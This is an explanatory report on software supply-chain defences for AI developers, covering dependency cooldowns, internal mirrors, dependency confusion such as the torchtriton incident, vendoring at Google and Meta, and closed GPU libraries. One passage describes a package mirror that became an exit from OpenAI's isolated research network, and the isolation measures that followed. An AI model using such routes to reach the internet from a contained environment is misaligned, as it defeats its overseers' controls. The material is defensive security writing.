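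Because of one installation in a build pipeline, OpenAI had to replace the certificate and every user of its Mac apps had to update. Replacing the certificate took several weeks. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, published new builds of the apps with a new certificate, checked that nobody had notarized unexpected software with the old one, and blocked any new notarization under it. It announced the incident on 10 April and gave users until 8 May to update, because revoking the old certificate at once could have stopped people from downloading the existing apps or opening them for the first time. After 8 May, older versions would get no more updates and might stop working.

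OpenAI named two mistakes in the workflow. The workflow referenced an action by a floating tag instead of a commit hash, and it had no minimumReleaseAge for new packages. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the new Axios release, which was less than three hours old. Whether a commit hash alone would have been enough depends on how the action obtained Axios, which OpenAI didn't explain. A commit hash would have kept the old Axios if the action's own files specified the exact version, but not if the action installed the latest compatible version from npm each time it ran.

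The workflow also downloaded new code from the internet into a process that handled a valuable secret. A safer design would install packages in one job and sign the finished app in another that downloads nothing. A training job that installs packages at startup has the same problem, because the credentials for the model weights are already in place.

### How much a short wait helps

If a malicious release is available for 3 hours and a company performs one fresh installation at a random time that day, the chance of installing it is 3/24, or 12.5%. With ten independent installations, the chance that at least one installs it is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. With 100, the chance is above 99.99%, and a large AI developer might run hundreds of automated installations a day.

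Real installations aren't spread evenly over time. The Axios release was available from 5:21 to 8:15 p.m. San Francisco time, when fewer engineers there would be at work but scheduled builds would still run. The calculation also applies only to installations that check for new versions. One that uses an existing lockfile can't pick up the bad release, however often it runs.

A seven-day cooldown prevents the installation of a malicious release if the registry removes it within seven days. If nobody finds the malware until the eighth day, the cooldown only postpones the problem. The wait therefore has to be longer than the time people need to discover an attack. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) calculates that 12 hours would have been enough for both the Axios attack and an earlier one, s1ngularity, whose packages were live for about four hours. It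 treats 12 hours as an aggressive minimum and cites one week as the common recommendation. Datadog also found that half of the organizations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

Waiting a week to install new package versions causes little trouble for most projects. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes how the security company added seven-day cooldowns to its own code, mostly with the help of an AI coding agent. It exempted internal packages so that engineers wouldn't have to wait a week for their colleagues' changes. One service crashed for a few minutes, but this was caused by a simultaneous switch from Poetry to uv, not the cooldown. Semgrep lets developers add their own exceptions. Research teams would probably need more exceptions than most, since a library may support a new model or accelerator only in its latest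 release.

### The evidence that cooldowns work

The most widely quoted figure comes from the security engineer William Woodruff, who examined ten supply-chain attacks in November 2025. Eight of them were discovered or removed less than a week after they began. Waiting 14 days to update would have stopped all but one, according to the passage quoted by insanitybit, a blogger who disagrees with him. The exception was the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks.

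Woodruff's sample is small and consists of well-known attacks. Even if the ten had been drawn at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about half and nine tenths. The list also can't include attacks that nobody has found yet, which a cooldown is least likely to stop. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and similarly concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases, but it has the same bias towards attacks that people caught.

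Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) measured how people use cooldowns in Dependabot, GitHub's tool that proposes dependency updates. Their paper, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, is the largest study of cooldowns so far. They started with the 10,000 most popular GitHub projects and kept the 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. They then read every change to those configurations from July 2025, when GitHub introduced the cooldown feature, to the end of April 2026.

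Only 135 projects, about 9%, had adopted a cooldown, and none gave it up entirely. The biggest monthly increases came in March and April 2026, around the time of the Axios attack, though the researchers didn't test whether the attack was the reason. Projects could set separate cooldowns for different types of dependency, such as Python packages and actions. Of the general delays, 64% were seven days. Very few projects used finer settings, such as a longer wait for major versions.

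Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases in which Tanaka and colleagues could find one. In 43 of those, the maintainers were responding to a warning from an automated checker, so many projects may have adopted cooldowns without thinking much about how long to wait. Adopters had a median of 360 contributors, compared with 179 for other projects. The researchers say their study doesn't show that cooldowns prevent attacks. Testing that would require comparing when projects installed malicious releases, with and without a delay.

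Their figures also predate July 2026, when GitHub gave Dependabot a three-day cooldown by default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Projects that don't want the cooldown now have to opt out. Three days would have been more than enough for Axios and for the LiteLLM releases, which PyPI blocked after about two and a half hours.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

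In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that cooldowns rely on people who haven't configured one to install new releases first and get hacked, which warns everyone else. He argues that even if cooldowns worked for individuals, they couldn't be sustained as a sensible or moral system for a whole ecosystem.

Woodruff answers that security companies scan new releases during the wait, so malware can be discovered without victims. Recent incidents partly support him. When attackers published malicious releases of the Python package telnyx in March 2026, reports from researchers whom PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine. But PyPI also received 13 reports from concerned users about LiteLLM, and an engineer running the software found the XZ backdoor. Scanners can probably replace early adopters in detecting crude malware that runs on installation, but they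 are less likely to do so for code that activates only on certain machines.

Paterson would move the wait to the registry. A new release would spend a few days in a public queue, where scanners and volunteers could inspect it before anyone could install it normally. Debian Linux already makes most packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A queue would also protect people who run an install command outside any project with its own cooldown. However, the registry would need staff to handle urgent exceptions, and PyPI and npm still publish new releases immediately. Until that changes, an AI developer could answer much of the free-rider objection by scanning releases during its own waiting period and reporting what it finds.

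### Attackers who wait as well

The eight-out-of-ten figure comes from a time when attackers could expect their victims to update quickly. insanitybit argues that we can learn little from it about a world in which most people wait, because attackers would adapt. Datadog also expects attackers to adapt and warns that patient ones may delay their malware until the cooldown has passed.

Delaying the payload gives others time to find it, though. For a week, scanners can read the malicious code even if it hasn't run, and the real maintainers can notice a release that none of them made. One of Axios's developers raised the alarm 77 minutes after publication, even though the attacker tried to delete the reports, and a dormant payload wouldn't have hidden that the release was unauthorized.

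That reasoning doesn't apply to an insider like the author of the XZ backdoor, whose colleagues expected him to publish releases. As cooldowns spread, they will probably stop a smaller share of attacks than they would have in 2025, but an attacker with a stolen account would still have a harder job.

### When the new release is the fix

Waiting to update is harmful when the new release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, The Next Web reported. News of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK, although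 nobody had reported mass exploitation.

A strict seven-day rule would have delayed the fixes until 28 October, two days after those reports. A three-day rule would have allowed them on the 24th. PHP is usually installed from an operating-system package or a container image, so the Python settings described above wouldn't have applied to it. But a serious flaw in a Python library would create the same conflict.

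Most tools exempt security fixes from the cooldown. Dependabot's ordinary updates look for any newer version and observe the cooldown, while its security updates run separately and start from GitHub's database of known vulnerabilities. When a new entry matches a version that a project uses, Dependabot proposes a fixed version immediately, however new it is. For the JavaScript tools pnpm and Yarn, it also sets their own cooldowns to zero for that update, as Nesbitt notes, because they would otherwise block the fix. A project gets these fixes only if it has turned on security updates and the alerts they depend on. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2024) tells maintainers to check this before they slow down ordinary updates.

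The exception to the cooldown depends on someone recording the flaw. If maintainers fix a vulnerability quietly and publish the advisory a week later, the update looks routine during that week and the cooldown delays it.

An attacker could also abuse the exception. insanitybit describes how someone who controls a package could publish a malicious version and then register a vulnerability in the previous one, so that automated tools quickly move everyone to the malicious version. The best defence is to have a person or a capable AI reviewer read the changes before an urgent update is installed. This is realistic because security fixes are often short, and a fix that also adds a new dependency, as the malicious Axios release did, should raise suspicion.

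A developer can also make an exception by hand, and it should be as narrow as possible. PyPI shows how to install one exact version with pip's waiting period set to zero. That setting applies to the whole command, so pip may also install brand-new versions of the package's dependencies. uv can lift the waiting period for a single package. Semgrep gives the package its own cutoff date instead of a permanent exemption. If shardloader needed an urgent fix published on a Monday, the researcher could set its cutoff to that Monday night. She would get the fix at once, and uv would still ignore a malicious version that appeared on Tuesday.

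## Serving packages from an internal mirror

Version pins and cooldowns work only in the projects that use them. A company that runs an internal mirror, its own package server, can make some of the same decisions once for every project that installs through it. For example, if the mirror holds back new releases for three days, all those projects get that cooldown, whatever their own settings. Vendors also call such a server a proxy, a private registry or, in Microsoft's case, a feed.

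### Caches and curated stores

Some mirrors are caches. When someone requests a package the cache doesn't have, it downloads the package from the public registry, passes it on and keeps a copy for later requests. Other mirrors are curated stores, which hold only packages the company has approved and refuse requests for anything else.

The researcher's installation of shardloader starts the same way with either design. Her pip settings contain the mirror's address. pip gets the list of shardloader versions from the mirror, picks one, reads the list of packages that version needs, and repeats this for each dependency until it has all 25 packages.

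With a cache, the installation almost always succeeds. If her colleagues have already installed 15 of the 25 packages, the cache sends its stored copies of those and fetches the other ten from PyPI. Unless the company has added a check, nobody has reviewed any of the packages, so she is hardly safer than if she had used PyPI directly. The company does gain a log of what she installed, and copies that remain available if PyPI is down or an author deletes a project.

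With a curated store, all 25 packages must already be there in compatible versions. If two are missing, pip reports that it can't find a matching version, and she has to work out that the package exists but hasn't been approved. If the store has only an old version of one dependency, pip may install an older release of shardloader that works with it, without warning her. She could then spend hours trying to find out why the new loader is no faster than the old one.

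The design matters most when a release turns out to be malicious. Suppose an attacker hijacks the account that publishes one of the 24 dependencies, and PyPI removes the bad release after two and a half hours, about as long as it took to block the LiteLLM releases.

| Time | Event | Cache | Curated store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The attacker publishes the release | Has no copy yet | Has no copy |
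| 11:00 | An automated job asks for the newest version | Fetches the bad release and stores it | Supplies the newest approved version |
| 12:30 | PyPI removes the release | Keeps its copy | Nothing changes |
| 15:00 | The researcher installs shardloader | May supply the bad release | Supplies the approved version |

The cache's behavior at 15:00 depends on the product. Some caches regularly refresh their list of versions from PyPI. They would stop offering the bad release to people who ask for the newest version, but might still supply the file to a project whose lockfile names it. The hash would match, because the lockfile recorded the bad file's hash. Other caches go on offering everything they have stored. Microsoft advertises permanence as a benefit of its mirror product, Azure Artifacts, which keeps a public package in a customer's feed "where only you can delete it". This helps when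 an author deletes a harmless package, but it also means that PyPI's removal of a malicious release doesn't protect a company that has already stored it.

A company with a caching mirror has to compare its stored files with lists of known malicious releases and delete the matches itself. The mirror's log shows which machines downloaded a malicious file, and checking it is much quicker than searching every machine. The company also has to clean the machines that downloaded the file, because pip keeps its own cache on each one.

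A curated store would also keep the release if a reviewer had approved it at 11:00, though a rule that new versions wait a few days before approval makes this unlikely. The larger drawback is labour, because somebody has to approve each new version, and the store will lack a security fix until they do.

The same software can often work either way. In Microsoft's Azure Artifacts, this depends largely on the permission to save packages from outside sources, which lets people and pipelines bring in public packages through a feed. An AI developer could give that permission to researchers and withhold it from training jobs. But if both use the same feed, anything a researcher saves becomes available to the training jobs too. The company would need a separate feed for training and a check on whatever moves into it.

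### Blocking the direct route

A mirror gives little control over which packages people install while they can still reach the public registries, because the mirror's address is only a setting in each installer. A researcher can override it for a single command, or paste an install command from a project's web page that contains a different address.

Many bypasses are probably accidental. uv doesn't read pip's configuration file, so if a company has configured only pip to use the mirror, anyone who switches to uv will download straight from PyPI. The installers conda, npm and Cargo each have their own settings too. pip can also install directly from a Git repository, and a build tool may run another program with a hard-coded download address.

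The company therefore has to enforce the rule on the network. It can block the addresses of known registries, which causes little disruption but misses Git hosts and unofficial copies of PyPI. Or it can block all outgoing connections except those to named destinations. Any build that has been downloading from elsewhere will then fail until an engineer routes the download through the mirror. These failures are annoying but useful, since each one reveals a download the company may not have known about. This stricter approach seems realistic for a training cluster, because a training job has few good reasons to connect to outside servers. It would be much harder to apply to the machine where the researcher reads other people's code all day.

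### How much of Microsoft's building uses its central feed

Microsoft has published more than most large firms about its own mirror. Its *Protect the software supply chain* describes a Centralized Feed Service that blocks malware, scans for viruses, looks for misleading names and quarantines new package versions before production code may use them. This is a curated store, but most of the curation is automated. A package has to pass the checks and wait out the quarantine, but it doesn't need a human sponsor.

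Microsoft automated the work because more than 78,000 of its build and release pipelines run each month. Teams used to configure them largely as they liked, which slowed the adoption of new security rules. Microsoft now supplies standard pipeline templates and can push a change to all the pipelines that use them. Microsoft says that by November 2025 nearly all production build pipelines and 94% of release pipelines used the templates.

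Using a template doesn't prove that a pipeline can't reach PyPI, and Microsoft has given separate figures for that:

| Date | Published figure |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Network isolation, which blocks direct access to public registries, is about 89% complete |
| July 2026 | Engineering defaults prevent 83% of pipelines from reaching unapproved package sources |

The July figure, from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), is the latest. It counts pipelines, whereas November's 89% describes progress on a programme of network changes, so the lower July figure probably doesn't show a fall.

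If the 83% applied to all 78,000 pipelines, about 13,000 could still download from sources Microsoft hasn't approved. This estimate is rough because the numbers come from different documents and may not cover the same pipelines. Many of the 13,000 may do nothing important, but one pipeline can be enough to cause harm. OpenAI had to replace its Mac signing certificate because of a single workflow.

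Microsoft recommends a more demanding measure to other companies, the percentage of production repositories that take open-source software only through the central feed. A repository with even one outside download would not count. Neither measure covers how much malware the feed stops or what researchers install by hand in notebooks.

Microsoft acknowledges that quarantined packages can hold up builds, that new versions reach production later, and that the feeds need continuous maintenance and support. Product teams can usually tolerate a delay of a few days. A research group that needs yesterday's release to use a new accelerator would find that harder, and would probably ask for exceptions often.

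### When a public package has an internal name

Suppose an AI developer keeps an internal package, here called labtokens, only on its own server, and an attacker registers labtokens on PyPI. Dependency confusion happens if an installer searches both places and takes the public copy. Keeping internal names secret is a poor defence because they turn up in published code and error messages.

AI developers are more exposed to this than many companies, because some of the software they need isn't on PyPI. For example, PyTorch publishes its nightly builds (daily test versions with the newest features) on its own index, a list of packages that an installer searches. People who wanted a nightly build therefore set pip to search both PyTorch's index and PyPI.

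In 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds for Linux needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch supplied from its own index. Somebody registered the same name on PyPI. According to PyTorch (2022), people who installed the Linux nightly with pip between 25 and 30 December received the PyPI package instead. PyTorch learned of the problem at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. It did not affect the stable releases.

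Pip pooled the versions of a package from all the indexes and took the highest one that fit, so whoever registered the name on PyPI could get their package installed instead of PyTorch's by choosing a high version number. PyTorch explained this as PyPI taking precedence over its own index, but pip didn't rank the indexes.

The fake package contained a program that ran when someone imported triton. PyTorch didn't do this by default, so some people who installed the package may never have run the program. On machines where it did run, it collected:

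- the environment variables, which often include passwords for cloud services
- the user's Git settings and SSH keys, which can open other servers
- the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory

The program uploaded only files smaller than 99,999 bytes. That limit would have excluded the weights of any large model, but an SSH key is only a few kilobytes, and a stolen key might have let someone return for the weights. The program sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses, so a firewall that inspected only web traffic could have missed it.

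The security company Wiz (2022) reports that the person who uploaded the package denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. Outsiders had no good way to check this, so anyone who had run the program still needed to replace their keys.

PyTorch renamed its torchtriton dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. It also withdrew the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton and told users to uninstall the affected packages and clear pip's cache.

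A company can now prevent most dependency confusion with the right settings and names:

| Place | Setting or naming rule | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| pip | Use `--index-url` to name the mirror as the only index, and avoid `--extra-index-url`, which adds another | The mirror has to choose between packages with the same name |
| uv | Keep the default, which stops at the first index that has the name, or tie a package to one index | With the default alone, a package missing from the internal index can still come from PyPI |
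| npm | Give internal packages a prefix the company has registered, such as `@examplelab/tokens`, and tie the prefix to the internal registry | Internal packages without the prefix |
| The mirror | Block public versions of any name the company uses internally | Internal names that nobody has added to the mirror yet |
| PyPI | Register a dummy package under each internal name | Somebody has to remember to do it for every new name |

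When pip points at a single mirror, the choice between internal and public versions of a package is made on the server instead of the researcher's machine, so the server needs a sensible rule. Azure Artifacts lacked one until February 2021. Microsoft's *Changes to Azure Artifacts Upstream Behavior* (2021) explains that its feeds had shown both kinds of version together, and announces a limit on access to public versions, which an administrator can override for a particular package. Microsoft warns that changes to this setting can take up to three hours to take effect, about as long as the malicious Axios release was available, so a company shouldn't rely on it in an emergency.

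A rule that favours internal packages wouldn't have been enough for a company that used PyTorch's nightly builds in 2022, because both the genuine torchtriton on PyTorch's index and the fake one on PyPI came from outside the company. The company would have had to configure its mirror to take torchtriton only from PyTorch's index, or copy the genuine file into the mirror. Hashes would have helped anyone who reinstalled an older nightly from a lockfile, but they would have done little for people who wanted each day's new build, who had to regenerate the lockfile daily and could have recorded the fake package's hash.

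### The mirror as a shared point of failure

If a whole company installs from one server, an attacker who takes over that server can replace a popular package for everyone at once. Lockfiles limit the damage, since a project that recorded the package's hash before the swap will reject the new file. But a project that creates its lockfile afterwards will record the malicious file's hash and accept it. Even an ordinary outage stops everyone from fetching new packages until the mirror is working again.

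A mirror poses a different kind of risk on an isolated network. Companies cut some training and test machines off from the internet, partly so that code running there can't send anything out. Jobs on these machines still need packages, so the company lets them connect to the mirror. If the mirror is a cache, it needs internet access to fetch packages it lacks, so the isolated machines can connect to a server that can reach the internet.

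That server usually runs a large program that another company or an open-source project wrote. The program may support dozens of package formats and have user accounts, upload functions and administration pages. It accepts requests from machines that run untrusted code, and it processes files written by strangers. A serious flaw in it could turn the exception into a general route to the internet, so it deserves at least as much review as the packages it supplies.

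In July 2026 a package mirror in OpenAI's research environment became a way out of an isolated network, according to OpenAI's account as The Record reported it. OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described more lasting changes:

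- OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds all the time whether or not it is using them.
- It added controls between riskier workloads and the internet. It designed them so that a break-in at one workload or one supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.
- It began to require stronger isolation for untrusted code, and for software that an attacker could take over while it processes a model's output.

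OpenAI reported that these changes came at great cost and delayed its research. In mid-August, many workloads involving its then-unreleased Astra model had yet to move to the new environments.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. Pearl's *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents* (2026) quotes the company's new view that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access". OpenAI also said it couldn't yet disconnect the infrastructure completely, because it still needed some external connections. Pearl describes a similar, incomplete separation at Anthropic.

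OpenAI's rule about a single break-in is a good test for any mirror. An ordinary cache fails it because someone who takes over the cache from inside the isolated network also gets its internet connection.

A curated store can pass if the company splits the work between two servers. One server, outside the isolated network, downloads and checks packages. The other is inside and has no route to the internet. The company copies approved files from the outer server to the inner one, and the firewall refuses any connection that starts from inside. Because pip can install from plain web pages that list files, the inner server needs no upload function and no code for fetching packages from elsewhere, which leaves far fewer places for a flaw. Malicious packages can still get in if the checks miss them, but they can't use the mirror to send anything out unless the attacker also defeats the firewall.

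The drawback is that nobody on the isolated network can get a new package on demand. The researcher will barely notice if the company copies approved files every hour, but she may lose several days if each transfer needs a signature from someone in security. In the meantime, she could try shardloader on a separate machine that uses an ordinary cache and has no access to model weights or private training data. If shardloader turns out not to be faster, nobody will need to approve the 25 packages for the cluster.

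## Keeping third-party source in the company's own code tree

Vendoring puts a package's source code in the company's own tree, whereas a mirror stores the package as its maintainers published it. Google and Meta have published a lot about vendoring. Both train large AI models, but they wrote their rules for ordinary software too, and some suit research code badly.

### What goes into third_party

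Google keeps outside code for google3, its main code tree, in a directory called third_party. According to Google's overview, the directory is for anything Google may not fully own, including commercial software, precompiled libraries and data as well as open source. Engineers must also use it for code from their own doctoral theses and snippets from Stack Overflow. Google bans outside code from the part of the tree set aside for experimental work. With all outside code in one place, Google can check a product's licences before launch and search everything at once after a security warning.

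The researcher who wants shardloader would first search the tree, because colleagues may already have imported some of the 25 packages. If they have imported 15, she would add each of the other ten in a separate change, with its own directory. If shardloader's repository contains its own copy of a compression library, she has to remove it and use the copy in third_party. Google's *Put the Code in (the Right) //third_party* bans packages inside other packages, partly because a bundled library may be an old version with known flaws.

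She imports each package's source, not its wheel. Under Google's *Get the Code*, the first change normally contains the code exactly as she downloaded it, even if it doesn't build yet. She makes her edits in a later change, so that anyone can see what Google altered and undo it. Google's *Document the Code and its Context* also requires four files with each new package:

| File | What it contains | What it is for |
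|---|---|---|
| OWNERS | Two full-time employees, or a pointer to another owners file | Gives everyone a contact for updates |
| BUILD | The type of licence, and any build rules | Tells the build system how to treat the package |
| LICENSE | The full text of the licence | Lets Google generate legal notices |
| METADATA | The source address, the version and the date of the last upgrade | Lets the security team match the copy with known flaws |

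The upgrade date is easy to get wrong. Google's *Third Party METADATA* tells engineers to enter the day they imported the code and to leave the date alone when they make a local change. Otherwise, a two-year-old copy with a one-line local fix would look new. The security team also needs the version, because a copy can be older than its import date suggests. If the researcher imports an October release in December, her copy lacks any fix from November.

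At the few hours per package that Google estimates, the ten could take her most of a week.

### What vendoring adds to a mirror

A mirror and a vendored copy both keep a package available after its author deletes it. With vendoring, an update also appears as a list of changed lines, which a colleague can review like any other change to the tree, whereas a mirror only stores the new version as another file.

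Patching is easier too. *How Google manages open source*, a post by Sonar, which sells dependency management, points out that after one update to third_party, every application in the tree builds with the new version. Google can also look up which programs use the library and tell their owners to deploy new builds, but the owners still have to do it. A training job that started three weeks ago will keep running the old code until someone restarts it.

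The XZ backdoor would not have activated at a company that vendored the source from the public repository, because the line that triggered the attack was only in the release archives. Google's metadata format accepts either a repository or an archive as the source, so the protection would have depended on which one the engineer chose.

### Keeping the copies current

Package owners at Google must watch for flaws and patch them. Google also expects them to help with upgrades that other teams need, even if their own team gains nothing, and to respond within five business days to approved changes that affect the whole tree. Teams that use a package must occasionally adapt their programs to a new version, and Google may ask them to help maintain the package. When a package has no owner, the teams that use it can adopt it, switch to another package, delete the code that calls it, or let their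 programs break when Google removes it.

Google's Fuchsia project sets deadlines for updating third-party dependencies that track published releases. If the code is used in production, its owners have 30 days to adopt a minor release and three months to adopt a major one. For code not used in production, the limits are 90 days and a year. The original project must also have had a release or commit within the past two years. Fuchsia monitors these requirements and notifies owners who fall behind.

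Google's *Third Party Reviews for Android* describes a semi-automated process that uploads a proposed change whenever the original GitHub project tags a newer version. The researcher would need something similar, because her ten new packages would have about five releases a week between them at the rate Montaruli and colleagues measured. She could skip most of those releases, but someone would have to notice the ones that fix security flaws.

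### Private changes

Once the source is in the tree, engineers can change it, and many vendor a library for that reason. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined public commits that explained why developers had copied files. About 70% of the commits that vendored a library did so to patch or embed it because the original was broken, slow to change or unresponsive. Another 11% did so mainly to keep a copy available or reproducible.

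Each private change makes the next update harder, because an engineer has to reconcile it with whatever the original project has changed since. Meta accumulated too many such changes in its copy of WebRTC, an open-source library for audio and video calls. Meta's *Escaping the Fork* (2026) describes a multiyear effort to move more than 50 uses of the library from a heavily modified private copy back to the current version. The move fixed security vulnerabilities in the old copy.

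Meta still modifies WebRTC, but it now keeps each modification as a separate branch in a Git repository outside its main tree. Each branch has a stated purpose and a responsible team. When a new version of WebRTC comes out, engineers update each branch to that version, resolve any conflicts, test it and then combine the branches. Meta has moved from release 120 to release 145 this way.

Fuchsia keeps its local changes to a third-party project on the main branch of its own copy and merges new upstream code into that branch. If it takes permanent control of a project instead, it renames the fork to avoid confusion with the original, according to Fuchsia's *External dependencies*.

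Meta has also published a tool for vendoring Rust packages, which Fitzhardinge presents in *Reindeer* as a way to manage third-party code in a large shared tree. An engineer adds a package to a list, and the tool downloads the source of that package and its dependencies and writes the build instructions. According to the Reindeer manual, engineers should never edit the downloaded code by hand, because the tool may delete and regenerate it at any time.

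### One version for everybody

Google normally allows only one version of each package in third_party. *The One Version Rule* also prohibits a second copy under a different name. Two copies mean twice the upkeep, and the older one is likely to contain unflagged flaws, because vulnerability lists sometimes omit old versions and maintainers sometimes fix a security bug without realising it was one.

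The rule also prevents diamond dependencies. Suppose program A uses libraries B and C, which both use a package called Foo. If C's owners move to Foo 2 while B stays on Foo 1, A needs both versions and breaks, even though its owners changed nothing. Fixing the problem can take days or weeks.

The effect of a version conflict depends on the programming language. In C++ the program fails to build. In Java it may run with whichever version it finds. A Python environment can hold only one version of a package, so either B or C gets the wrong one. In Rust, two versions can almost always coexist in a program. Reindeer's manual still recommends a single version, but it allows a second when a large change makes a full upgrade impractical.

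Google approves every exception that lasts less than a month, and engineers can start work before they get a reply. A longer exception needs approval in advance, a director's signature, and a migration plan that estimates time and staff. These plans usually allow three months for software. Google rarely grants permanent exceptions.

### The new loader and the old experiment

Suppose shardloader needs version 2.1 of a numerical package, here called arraykit, but the tree contains version 1.9. Forty programs in the tree use arraykit, including an experiment from last year that calls a function the maintainers removed in version 2.0.

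Google's guidance suggests a way to find out how bad the problem is. The researcher adds arraykit 2.1 to the tree but hides it from other programs. She then prepares a change that would switch everyone to it, and runs the tests of every program affected. Say 36 programs pass, three need a few edited lines, and the old experiment fails. She and arraykit's owners now have four options:

| Option | What happens | Who pays | Main drawback |
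|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade everyone | The tree moves to 2.1 | The owners of the four broken programs, with help from whoever makes the upgrade | The old experiment's results may change |
| Temporary second version | The tree holds 1.9 and 2.1 until a deadline | arraykit's owners, who maintain both, and later the experiment's owner | No Python program can easily use both |
| Separate environment | The old experiment keeps 1.9 in its own container image | The experiment's owner, plus anyone who has to track flaws in the frozen copy | The tree's fixes no longer reach it |
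| Refusal | The tree stays on 1.9 | The researcher, through slower training | The cost is easy to overlook |

Google's default is to upgrade everyone. It expects to be able to make a working upgrade with 30 days' notice, and it makes users responsible for fixing their own programs. If the old experiment had no test that failed visibly, Google would be unlikely to undo the upgrade for it. This policy is reasonable for a product with a permanent team but harsh on an experiment whose author has moved to another project. Without some such rule, though, one abandoned program could keep the other 39 from upgrading.

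Passing tests may not be enough for research code. If arraykit 2.1 adds numbers in a different order, rounding errors will differ slightly, and over a long training run the old experiment could produce a measurably different model. Most tests check for crashes and wrong answers, so they would miss this. An engineer would have to spend time repeating part of the run with both versions and comparing the results, which also takes accelerator time.

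A temporary second version gives the experiment's owner time to do that. Keeping two versions stops working when a single program needs both, for example an evaluation job that uses shardloader to feed data to the old experiment's code. Meta had this problem when it wanted to compare old and new versions of WebRTC inside the same apps. Its engineers wrote scripts to rename the conflicting parts of each version, and added a layer that directed every call to one version or the other. The layer took more than 10,000 lines of code, and the whole project changed hundreds of thousands. That much work made sense for a library that serves billions of users, but it would be hard to justify for one data loader.

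Refusal can cost money even though it takes no work. If shardloader would cut 3% from the cost of a $1 million training run, refusing it costs $30,000 per run. An engineer could probably repair the old experiment for less.

If people need the old experiment only to reproduce last year's results, a separate environment is better than an upgrade because it keeps the arithmetic unchanged. The company should keep that environment away from current weights and credentials, since its software will become less safe as it ages. If people are still building on the experiment, its owner should migrate it while the tree briefly holds both versions.

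### How far copies fall behind security fixes

Vendored code in public projects often goes unrepaired for years. PointCloudLibrary, a library for processing 3D scans, kept a flaw in code copied from the compression library zlib for almost nine years after the flaw became known. He and colleagues measured how common such delays are. They drew one sample from all public commits they could trace and another from commits that had copied files with known vulnerabilities. For vendored code they found:

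| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Copies with a traceable record of their origin | 10.5% |
| Copies with a record of the version | 2.3% |
| Copies whose newest files were over a year old when copied | 31% |
| Vulnerable copies that someone later repaired | 44–83% |
| Median time from the original fix to the repair | 677 days |

The repair rate is a range because repairs are hard to identify. The lower figure counts only projects in which the exact corrected file later appeared, so it misses fixes that developers wrote themselves. The higher figure counts any later edit to the vulnerable file, even an unrelated one. The median covers only copies that somebody eventually changed, and including untouched copies would make it worse.

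These numbers illustrate the risk of vendoring without rules. Google's METADATA file records the information that about nine in ten public copies lack, and Fuchsia's 30-day limit for minor releases is far shorter than 677 days. But owners can miss a deadline, and the study covers no private code, so it doesn't measure how quickly owners at either project update. Ordinary dependencies also lag. He and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 81.5% of systems kept outdated dependencies with known vulnerabilities. Standard scanners can detect a package listed in a lockfile, but they usually miss files copied into a tree.

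A company can make up for this by comparing a hash of every file in its tree with the hashes of known vulnerable files, as He and colleagues suggest. The check needs no metadata, but it only finds exact copies, so it would miss a vulnerable file in which the company has changed even one line.

A repaired copy still has to reach the programs that use it. GDAL, a library for geographic data, copied a fix for its image-reading code within three days. The fix then took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL. A company that builds everything from one tree can shorten this second delay considerably, because it controls both the library and the programs.

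### Whether AI makes updates cheaper

Much of the work of updating a vendored library is adapting the programs that call it, reconciling private changes and fixing broken builds. Coding agents can do a lot of this and check their work by running the tests. Moving every program to the new version should therefore take less effort, which would weaken the case for keeping old versions.

Measurements are scarce, though. Meta is training agents to resolve most of the conflicts between its private changes and new WebRTC releases, and developing others to fix build errors, but its April 2026 account includes no success rate. The speed-up it reports came from a conventional program that generated code for the layer between the two WebRTC versions. Engineers using that program finished three or four pieces a day instead of one.

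AI also makes it easier to avoid the dependency. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) presents zerodep, a collection of Python modules that its developers wrote with the help of language models to replace outside packages. Each module has tests that compare its behaviour with a reference. The researcher could have an agent rewrite a few of shardloader's smallest dependencies in the same way. Her company would then be the only maintainer of that code, which would prevent a stranger from slipping malware into a new release but would also mean losing outside users' bug reports and fixes. This looks sensible for 50 lines that parse file names, but much less so for a compression library or anything that handles encryption.

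Agents help less with the old experiment's arithmetic. An agent can replace the missing function in an afternoon, but the comparison runs would still need accelerators, and a person would have to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

### Closed GPU libraries

Some of the most important software in an AI system can't be vendored as source because its maker doesn't release the source. NVIDIA supplies cuBLAS, which does matrix arithmetic on its GPUs, and cuDNN, which does common neural-network operations, as compiled files. Parts of its driver are closed too. Other layers are open, including PyTorch and NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs. A company can build much of its training software from source, but on NVIDIA hardware that software usually calls closed code that handles the model's weights directly.

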